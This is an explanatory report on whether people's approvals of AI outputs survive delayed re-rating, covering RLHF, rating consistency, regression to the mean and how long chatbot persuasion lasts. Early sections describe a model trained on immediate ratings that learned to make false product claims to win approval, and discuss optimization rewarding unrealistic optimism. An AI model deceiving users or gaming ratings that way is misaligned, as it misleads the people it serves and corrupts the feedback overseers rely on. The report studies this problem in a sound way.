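# Do human approvals of AI outputs survive later reflection?

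## What it means for an approval to survive

An approval is a person's favourable judgment of something an AI system has produced: a high rating, a choice of one answer over another, or permission to go ahead with an action. Companies that build chatbots collect large numbers of approvals and train their models to earn more. Firms that use AI in their own work also rely on approvals, as when an employee looks over code or a draft contract and accepts it. In both settings, people tend to judge quickly and only once. Whether they would give the same approval a day or a month later can be tested. Psychologists have studied a related question, how long persuasion lasts, since the 1940s. Research that asks people to rate the same AI output twice is much newer.

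Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets has it. Only the chatbot has access to the product data. It says that two of the three qualify. The shopper finds the answer clear and helpful, gives the conversation five stars, and buys one of the two. The set that arrives turns out to be a 4K model. The five stars stay in the company's records, but the shopper would not give them again. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) obtained the same false claim from a real language model after training it on ratings that a second model, playing the customer, gave at the end of each conversation.

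Delayed re-rating means asking the same person to judge the same output again after an interval. The approval survives if the second judgment is still favourable. A reversal is a second judgment that falls on the other side of the line between approval and disapproval. A shopper who goes from five stars to four still approves, while one who goes from five to two has reversed. Three stars could fall on either side, so a researcher has to fix the line before looking at the data. If the first judgment was a choice between two answers, a reversal means choosing the other answer. People sometimes contradict themselves even when nothing has changed, so the figure of interest is the excess reversal, the part of the reversal rate that goes beyond this ordinary inconsistency.

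### How approvals become training data

The best-known way of training a model on approvals is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much people would like an answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the recorded choices.

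The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Let A be the false answer that two of the televisions have 8K resolution, and B the true answer that none of them does. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that 73 shoppers in 100 will pick the false answer. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 would give about 95.

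To fit the reward model, developers use this formula in reverse, adjusting the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 shoppers picked A on the spot, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Now suppose the same 100 people choose again once the televisions have arrived, and only 20 still pick A. The best-fitting gap becomes the logarithm of 20/80, or about −1.4, and optimization will push the language model towards the truthful answer instead of the false one. The formula has no term for when a person chose, so the scores reflect people's preferences at whatever time the developers happened to ask.

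People nearly always give their approval at the end of the conversation, within minutes of the output. Liang and colleagues note that RLHF relies mostly on immediate assessments of single interactions, and the shopping assistants they know of learn from satisfaction on the spot. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace this practice to early RLHF work by Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to compare pairs quickly, separately from any later use of what they were comparing. Later training pipelines kept that structure. People often label an output before they have acted on it, checked its claims or experienced its consequences.

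For many requests, such as for a synonym or a limerick, people can judge most of the answer's value immediately. But the value of advice depends on what happens after the person follows it, so a rating at the end of the conversation is a forecast, made with beliefs the chatbot has just supplied. Liang and colleagues argue that training on these forecasts gives a model an incentive to be unrealistically optimistic, since an answer that raises the user's expectations raises the rating whether or not the expectations come true. One mistaken rating among thousands would hardly matter, but optimization is a search for whatever earns high ratings, and if a certain kind of mistake reliably earns them, the search will tend to find it.

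### Time, thought and information

If developers wait a week before asking a person again whether they approve of an output, time has passed, the person may have thought more about the output, and they may have learned something new about it. Each of these can change the person's judgment without the others.

People can reverse an approval simply because time has passed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how preferences change, including work on present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. When two rewards are both well in the future, people often plan to wait for the larger, later one. As the time approaches, they switch to the smaller one they can have now, though no fact about either has changed. A student might approve a chatbot's strict revision timetable on Friday and resent it at seven on Monday morning. Hunger,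 arousal and lack of money also change how people value the same option, and these states come and go. Over time, the pull of a persuasive answer may fade, or the reader may forget the warning that came with it.

A reflective rating is a second rating that a person gives after more thought but without new information. It does not require a delay. The shopper could reread the chatbot's answer straight away and notice that it included no model numbers and no source for the claim about resolution.

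New information comes from a source other than the output or the person's own thinking. In the shopper's case, the source is the television itself. A hindsight rating is one that a person gives after seeing what followed from the output. New information doesn't require a delay either, since someone could have shown the shopper the manufacturer's specifications a minute after the chatbot answered.

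The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose 100 shoppers approve the chatbot's advice and 30 of them withdraw their approval a week later, after delivery. If nearly all of the 30 would have withdrawn it immediately had someone asked them to reread the answer carefully, the developer can keep collecting labels on the day and pay raters to spend ten more minutes on each. If the answer was so fluent and plausible that rereading would not have helped, and shoppers could discover the problem only once they had the television, then paying for slower rating is a waste of money and the developer has to find a way to show raters the outcomes. A figure of 30 in 100 is equally consistent with both explanations, and also with a third, that the shoppers' enthusiasm wore off.

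To tell these apart a study needs several groups who make the same first judgment and then go through different things before the second.

| Second rating | Time passes | More thought | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, after a prompt to reconsider | No | Yes | No |
| A week later, no prompt, outcome hidden | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A week later, after a prompt to reconsider, outcome hidden | Yes | Yes | No |
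| A week later, after seeing the outcome | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

Comparing people who get a prompt to reconsider with people who don't, when both wait a week without seeing the outcome, gives an estimate of what deliberate thought adds. Comparing people who saw the outcome with people who waited as long without seeing it gives an estimate of what information adds. In practice the groups are not cleanly separated, because nobody can stop participants from thinking about an answer or looking something up. This is why "perhaps" appears twice in the table.

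Studies of everyday chatbot use have had to give up this kind of control. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation when it ends, and again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. By then the user has waited, has probably thought about the trip, and has looked at other websites. Participants who revised their ratings attributed the change more to checking outside sources and reconsidering their options than to the passage of time. These explanations are useful, but they are self-reports. Checking a source also brings in new information, while reconsidering options may involve only further thought. The study had no group that waited without learning anything new, so it cannot separate the effects of time, further thought, and new information.

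### Whether the later judgment deserves more weight

A reversal shows that two judgments differ. It takes a further argument to show that the second is the better one.

The shopper based their first rating on a false belief about the television, which the chatbot's wording could influence. They based their hindsight rating on the television itself, so the wording mattered less. When the outcome shows whether an output's claim was true, a person who has seen the outcome knows more, and it would be odd to prefer their earlier rating.

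Reflective ratings have a weaker claim because the person has learned nothing new, but they can benefit from better attention. Gebreegziabher and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychology, observe that quick judgments tend to rely on easy cues such as fluency and coherence, while slower ones can consider longer-term goals and what a person gives up by choosing one option. An older philosophical idea also supports reflective ratings. People have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes they wanted cigarettes less, and a judgment that takes these into account has some claim to represent the whole person.

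Still, a later judgment isn't more authoritative just because it's later. With the student's revision timetable, the first judgment looks wiser because it was made at a calm distance, while the second comes from someone who wants to stay in bed. Making a choice can also affect how people judge it afterwards. Kanwal and Tran cite many experiments in which people came to value the option they had chosen more and the one they had rejected less, mostly when their preferences were weak to begin with. They also cite research in which past investment kept people committed to a failing course. A buyer who has spent a thousand pounds on a television therefore has a motive to keep approving of the advice. The wording of a question can change the answer too. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two figures are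 equivalent. So a second questionnaire may produce a reversal just because its wording is different.

Hindsight ratings can also mislead, because they depend partly on luck. If a chatbot recommends the most reliable TV on the market and the shopper happens to receive a faulty one, the shopper may rate good advice badly. This luck should average out over many buyers, but not in a single label. The opposite error, approving of a bad answer, is harder to catch. If the chatbot misstates the TV's resolution and the shopper never checks it, the shopper will keep approving of the answer no matter how many times they re-rate it.

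Kanwal and Tran's main concern is that AI systems help form the preferences by which people later judge them. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day for a month before the second rating is hardly an independent judge of the first answer, and if their approval survives, that may only show that the influence has continued. For reasons like these, it seems best to judge a later rating by what the person gained between the two ratings, and from whom. Gebreegziabher and colleagues are also cautious, and their system records both ratings without determining which is correct.

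### What developers say about reflection

The idea that a person's considered judgment should count for more than their immediate one already appears in documents that AI companies publish about how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of a long statement of intended values, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude "are those that a person would endorse on reflection". If someone asks for a piece of code and is happy never to learn how to write it, the reliance is fine. The case is different if they have said they want to improve. In the same passage, they warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment", but also that one should not be overly paternalistic about where that long-term interest lies.

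OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The company revised it on 29 October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values beyond the literal instructions. In the passage most relevant to approvals, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more deliberately. This is close to the distinction between hindsight and reflective ratings, whereas Anthropic's phrase leaves open what reflection includes. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may raise the point and help the user think it over,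 but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one "the user has already made".

Both companies concede that their models do not always live up to these documents. Askell and colleagues say so in the preface, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Following either standard is also difficult in practice, because a model has to predict what a person would think later. It can partly learn this from ordinary text, which contains many examples of people regretting emails and purchases. But someone has to ask the users again later to find out whether the model's predictions are accurate.

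## How often people change a rating when nothing else has changed

Suppose a company asks users to rate an answer again a week after they approved it, and a quarter now disapprove. To work out the excess reversal, the company has to know how many would have switched even if nothing had changed. The relevant measure is test-retest agreement, which is how often, or how closely, a person's second rating of an item matches the first.

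In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed research that uses language data and found that papers often report how well annotators agree with each other, but rarely how consistent each annotator's own ratings are when repeated. So for most preference datasets, nobody knows how often people would change a rating when nothing else has changed.

### A repeat after three days

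A few researchers have measured test-retest agreement directly for chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) took questions that people had previously asked ChatGPT and generated two new answers to each. The same model wrote both answers, but it had personal details about the user for only one. The researchers kept the pairs that differed most in substance, which should have made choosing easier. Participants then either chose the answer they would rather receive and said whether it was much better or slightly better, or rated the two "about the same".

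Ten of the participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They stuck with their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had originally called one answer much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, and the range is probably wider because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be chance. The other 32% may not all be reversals, since some participants may have moved to "about the same".

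Even if all 32% were reversals, it is possible that nobody changed their mind. Suppose each participant has a settled preference between the two answers. In any one session they report it with probability p, and otherwise they report the opposite, perhaps because they skimmed a paragraph or happened to dwell on a minor fault. The two sessions agree if the person reports the settled preference both times or misses it both times, so

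P(same side twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People who state their own preference correctly four times out of five will contradict themselves in 32% of repeats. The same calculation gives a p of about 0.85 for strong preferences and 0.71 for slight ones.

On this model, one label in five differs from the settled view of the person who gave it, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict the labels. The researchers trained a reward model that correctly predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences. Even one that always predicted people's settled views would have matched only about 85% of those labels.

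Two ratings cannot confirm the model, though, because the result would be the same if participants always reported accurately and a third of them really had changed their minds in three days. Varying the interval would help, because random slips should be about as common after a day as after a month, whereas real changes should accumulate. Asking more often also helps. With p = 0.8, the majority of three independent answers matches the settled preference about 90% of the time, but averaging answers from one day cannot show whether the preference changes later.

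### Raters who change less

Some raters are much more consistent. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which three physicians compared answers from GPT-4o and two medical models without knowing which model had written each answer. They repeated the exercise two weeks later without access to their earlier responses. About 83% of their labels stayed the same, even though they could also answer "neutral" or "none".

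One physician repeated ratings more consistently than the other two, scoring 0.93 on the intraclass correlation (ICC) compared with 0.65 and 0.60. The ICC, the usual measure of consistency, is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects lasting differences instead of inconsistency, and a value of 1 means perfect repetition. By the same measure, the physicians' agreement with each other about which answers were more factual was close to zero. So at least some of them were consistently wrong about the facts, or consistently meant something different by "factual". The company behind the study, John Snow Labs, also made the two medical models, which is a reason for caution about the ranking of the models, though less obviously about the repeated ratings.

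*Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026) reports similarly consistent ratings from a consultant orthodontist, who scored chatbot answers about jaw surgery and re-scored 20 of them four weeks later. Agreement between the two sets of scores, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 for accuracy, 0.80 for reliability and 0.75 for overall quality. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. By comparison, 68% agreement on a choice between two equally popular options gives a kappa of only 0.36. However, the orthodontist's results come from only one person and 20 answers.

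These raters were experts applying stated criteria to a subject they knew. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* only said which answer they would rather receive, a question with no answer to look up, which probably explains part of the difference. More detailed instructions did not make people more consistent in *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, where they labelled the sentiment of sentences and repeated 72 of them after a week. People with minimal instructions gave the same label 80.2% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those with detailed instructions. The researchers had predicted that detailed instructions would increase consistency, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

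A short interval can also make people look consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar pairs of chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. Each saw three pairs again later in the same survey, with the order swapped. Of the 24 repeats, 16 to 19 matched exactly, depending on whether the question was about overall similarity, form or meaning, and none was off by more than one point. But as few as 12 other items separated a pair from its repeat, so people may have remembered their answers. They were also rating how similar the answers were, not which one they preferred.

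When the scale is finer, people rarely give the same score twice. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) slipped duplicates into sets of machine translations that professional translators were scoring out of 100. A translator's two scores for the same text differed by 5.5 to 14.1 points on average, depending on the task's layout. Scores from different translators differed by 13.4 to 20.0 points.

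Developers more often measure agreement between people, which also reflects each person's inconsistency. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Inconsistency alone could explain the remaining 29%, since two experts with identical opinions would agree only 68% of the time if each reported those opinions with probability p = 0.8. If all the experts had the same opinions, 71.4% agreement would correspond to a p of about 0.83. If their opinions sometimes differed, each expert must have been more consistent than that.

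### Sixty-three scientists and a repeated idea

The most detailed evidence comes from a harder task, judging research ideas that nobody has tried yet. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, recruited 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University, a third of them faculty. Each rated seven ideas in their own field on two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. An AI system had generated six of the ideas. The seventh, the control, was a human-written idea from a recent paper by other scientists, and it was the same both times. Participants did not know that it would come back. They scored every idea's overall quality from 0 to 10, and also scored it on eight dimensions such as originality and clarity.

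For the control idea, the ICC between the two overall scores was 0.586, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.348 to 0.759. This is similar to the reliability of some expert ratings unrelated to AI. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 61 raters in Germany judged the value of hospital pharmacists' interventions twice, 14 days apart, and their ICCs ranged from just over 0.60 to 0.74. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at the Duke level of reliability, a person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before one could be 95% confident that the change was more than measurement error, so a scientist who gave an idea 8 in the first session and 4 in the second may not have changed their mind.

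The average rose by only 0.44 points, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true shift could have been zero. The weight scientists implicitly gave to originality, clarity and the other dimensions didn't change significantly either.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as drift, in which people keep their priorities while their standards move. The results fit just as well if each scientist had a fixed opinion and reported it with a good deal of error. That would also produce a moderate ICC, a roughly unchanged average and priorities that look stable. The team found no significant effect on the shift from the length of the gap, the time of day or the quality of the ideas that came just before, but with one control idea per person, they could have missed a modest one.

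The second session also tested whether people like an AI system's output more after it is tuned to their ratings. For the first session, an AI evaluator with default settings had picked six ideas for each scientist from a pool of 100. The team then adjusted the evaluator to match the scientists' scores, and it picked six from the same pool again. The new picks scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but that difference alone does not show that the tuning helped.

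But the control idea's rating had risen by 0.44 over the same period, even though nobody had improved the idea. When the team subtracted each scientist's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas, the gain of 0.29 became a loss of 0.156, with a confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454. On average, nearly half the ideas in the two sets were the same, which would dilute any real gain, so the team repeated the analysis without the overlapping ideas. The raw gain was then 0.57, and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was still indistinguishable from zero.

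It is safer to conclude that the raw gain was no evidence of success than that the tuning failed. Scores for the control, an idea that had not changed, rose by at least as much as the raw gain. But each correction depends on a single re-rated idea, and individual scores for that idea moved up or down by about two points between sessions. The confidence interval includes both zero and the original 0.29.

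### Why the best-rated outputs do worse the second time

The Duke team chose its control ideas before any participant had rated them, so there was no reason to expect their scores to fall. There is reason to expect a fall when people re-rate only the items they first rated highly, as happens whenever a company goes back only to the outputs that users approved.

Let X1 be a person's first score for an output and X2 the second. Each is the sum of a lasting opinion T and an error peculiar to the occasion:

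X1 = T + e1 and X2 = T + e2

The errors average zero, have the same spread, and are independent of each other and of T. If m is the average score of all the outputs, the best straight-line prediction of X2 from X1 passes through m and has the slope Cov(X1, X2) / Var(X1). The two scores have only T in common, so the covariance is Var(T), and the slope is Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)). This ratio is also the correlation between the two scores, r. Therefore

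E[X2 | X1] = m + r(X1 − m)

The formula is exact if opinions and errors follow normal distributions, and otherwise it is the best linear approximation. If the average is 5 and the correlation is 0.6, close to the Duke figure, an output that first scored 8 has an expected second score of 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.8, and one that first scored 2 has an expected second score of 3.2. This regression to the mean happens because an output usually gets an 8 partly because the person likes it and partly because that day's error raised the score, and the error doesn't repeat.

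A drop of this size is enough to cause many reversals. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the line between approval and disapproval is at 6, about 31% of the outputs that first scored 8 will fall below the line on the second rating. The Duke figure may overstate how consistently one person can tell good outputs from bad, because each scientist rated a different control idea and part of the stable variation came from some scientists being stricter than others.

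The reversal rate for yes-or-no approvals also depends on how many of the outputs are good. Suppose a reviewer's settled view is that 30 of 100 drafts are good, but each reading matches that view only 80% of the time. The reviewer approves 24 of the 30 good drafts and, by mistake, 14 of the 70 bad ones. On a second reading, 16 of these 38 approvals become rejections, a reversal rate of 42%. If 70 of the drafts are good instead, the reviewer approves 62 at first and again reverses 16, a rate of 26%. So a company can't use another study's reversal rate as its baseline, even if the raters are equally careful, unless good outputs are about as common in both.

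The effect grows when people pick the best of many outputs. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate several and keep the one with the highest rating. If someone rates 16 outputs and the scores are normally distributed, the top score will be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average. With r = 0.6, the same output will score only about 1.06 standard deviations above the average when rated again. On the scale above, its score falls from 8.5 to 7.1.

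| Outputs rated | Expected top score, in SDs above average | Same output on re-rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |

Choosing by rating still works, because the winner is better than average and more candidates give a better winner. But only 60% of the winner's apparent advantage is real, and its score drops further on re-rating as the selection gets stricter. An AI developer who picks the highest-rated outputs from thousands should expect their scores to fall on re-rating, even if raters' opinions are stable.

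When outputs are selected for their high first scores, the second score is on average a better guide to the rater's lasting opinion. This advantage doesn't come from reflection, because a second rating an hour later would be as good as one a month later if the rater had forgotten the first.

### Whether there was a preference to begin with

All these calculations assume that people have a settled opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the people who label data for RLHF often don't have one. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers about the same political issue at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

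Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone who reads a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might sincerely admire its balance one day and just as sincerely find it evasive another. Unlike non-attitudes, which contain no information about what a person values, constructed preferences contain some, but that information depends on the circumstances in which the person gave the rating.

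Repeated ratings are a surprisingly poor way to measure how common non-attitudes are. The 68% agreement after three days could occur if everyone has a preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time. It could equally occur if people have firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and choose at random with equal odds in the other 64%, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. A third rating would not distinguish these cases, since all three ratings would agree 52% of the time in both. A fourth would barely distinguish them, since all four ratings would agree 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

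Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100, and found 683 pairs where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by 15 points or more. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

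The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, so it does not mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which exchanges could give anyone a reason to prefer something. Even with a greeting, which is an easy case, a person might have a settled dislike of cheerful chatbots. Non-attitudes about greetings also do little harm, because a model has little to learn from those ratings either way.

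Their evidence from a second dataset, PluriHarms, is more worrying. People rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100, and one annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a request for the same help in different technical language. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Random inconsistency would tend to cancel out across annotators instead of pushing the average in one direction. However, part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

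The main reply to the argument is that an inconsistent preference is still a preference. If someone chooses answer A over answer B 75% of the time, A is the better answer for them, and a model that learns from many such choices will get this right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, and agree that people probably have stable views when one answer is clearly better. But they object that the same statistical treatment also counts random choices as preferences, along with choices that change with the wording of a request or the order of the answers. In response to the suggestion that annotators were careless, they say the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

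If the argument is right, some people who reverse a rating haven't changed their minds, because they had no view of the answer either time. A developer gains nothing by training on their later rating instead of the earlier one. One simple precaution is to ask people how strongly they prefer an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this and, because slight preferences had proved so unstable, used only the strong ones to build and test its reward model. The drawback is that weak preferences may be most common on the contested questions where developers most need guidance. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering out inconsistent ratings produces better reward models.

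## How the effect of persuasion fades

People sometimes approve of an answer because it persuaded them of something. If the persuasion wears off, their approval may fade too, even if they judge carefully and have a settled view of what makes a good answer. Most of the evidence on how fast persuasion fades comes from experiments in which a chatbot argues for an opinion and researchers ask people for their views again weeks or months later.

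### Measuring what is left

In a typical experiment, participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. Chance then decides whether they talk with a chatbot that argues for the proposal or chat with one about something unrelated, such as pets. Everyone rates the statement again straight afterwards, and the researchers contact them later for a third rating. People who had the unrelated chat are the control group, and the effect of persuasion at any point is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at that point, usually after an adjustment for where each person started. The retained share is the fraction of the immediate effect that is still measurable at follow-up:

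retained share = (persuaded − control, at follow-up) / (persuaded − control, immediately)

Measuring how much of a persuasive effect lasts requires a control group, because opinions can also shift for other reasons. Suppose the persuaded group and the control group both start at 45, and the persuaded group rises to 57 after the conversation and is at 52 a month later. If news coverage has meanwhile moved the control group to 48, only 4 of the original 12 points are still due to the conversation. The retained share is then 33%, not the 58% obtained by comparing 52 with the starting 45. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each discussed the same topic with a chatbot once a week for four weeks and reported each time how far their opinion had changed. Every participant discussed one of the study's topics every week, so there was no control group and the retained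 share cannot be calculated.

Some participants never answer the follow-up, so researchers should calculate both the immediate and later effects using only the people who did. Politeness is harder to correct for. Right after ten minutes with a chatbot, people may report more agreement than they feel because they can guess what the researchers hope to see. If they answer more frankly a month later, the effect will seem to have faded even though their opinion didn't change.

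### Political opinions after one month and after ten

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk with language models that argued for a fixed position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after the first experiment, the researchers recontacted people who had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the persuasive effect remained from their first conversation and 42% from their second.

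A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on ten British policy questions. In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back, and 2,782 people rated the policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. In the conversations with follow-up ratings, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5%.

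These percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the retained share could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, even if the initial effect was exactly 12.9 points. For the human persuaders, the range runs from below zero to 26%. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive after ten months, but it had started 5.6 points ahead, and the data do not show that its effect fades more slowly. The researchers planned the follow-up after the main experiments and did not preregister it, though they reused their preregistered statistical models.

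The two projects suggest that the fading slows over time. An effect that lost 60% of its size every month would shrink to about 1% of its original size after five months and 0.01% after ten. Even the bottom of the range for AI, 3%, is higher than either figure. It seems more likely that much of the effect disappears within weeks and a small remainder lasts, perhaps because a few people change their minds for good. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different models, issues and participants.

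American studies have found similar losses. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment before the 2024 presidential election in which a six-minute chat with a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale. About a third of the study's persuasive effect remained a month later, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Changes in feelings about people may fade faster than changes in opinions about candidates. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes discussing with a chatbot how Republicans think about environmental policy. The chat made them feel warmer towards Republicans, but only about 21% of that effect remained after one week.

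Effects on behaviour can fade too. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants who had talked with an AI fundraiser gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect any effect of the conversation on how much participants donated.

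### Effects that lasted

The best-known exception concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten days and two months later, belief had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

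*Science* later attached a warning to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers reported that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, released in September 2026, has 2,044 people in the primary analyses, and its summary still describes an effect that remained two months later. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The figures above come from the original article and may shift a little, but there is no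 good reason to discard the finding.

Changes in moral views have also proved fairly durable, though in smaller studies. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. In the second session, each person discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules, such as a ban on harming an innocent person, or from consequences. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured good consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their original size. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so these figures don't show how far each group moved from where it would otherwise have been. Participants may also have remembered some of their earlier answers.

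*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot's arguments for leniency had about the same effect after two weeks as they did at first. Fifty-three people, mostly in their early twenties, rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, and a chatbot then tried to shift some of their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating among the 47 people who returned fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. The paper reports this as a growing effect, but ratings of the control scenarios, which people had discussed with a neutral chatbot, also fell slightly over the two weeks. After subtracting that drift, the effect was 0.47 points both times, so about 100% of it was retained.

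Regression to the mean could also have moved the ratings in this experiment. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so regression would move ratings in the same directions without any persuasion. The average rating in the control scenarios was near the midpoint, so high and low ratings could drift inwards there without changing the average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out.

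Outside opinion surveys, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed patients who were given access to a medical chatbot around a clinic visit. It found an effect on medical testing that was still present at visits three to six months later, when the chatbot link no longer worked. One conversation may have changed what patients asked their doctors for. Patients may also have kept consulting other AI tools, which would have renewed the influence before it could fade.

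### Weighing arguments and relying on cues

Retained shares range from about 14% to about 100%, and the length of the wait explains only part of the difference.

| Study | What the chatbot changed | Wait | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 21% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral principles | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% |
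| Teng and colleagues | Moral ratings, towards leniency | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British political opinions | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | British political opinions | Median 10 months | 14% |

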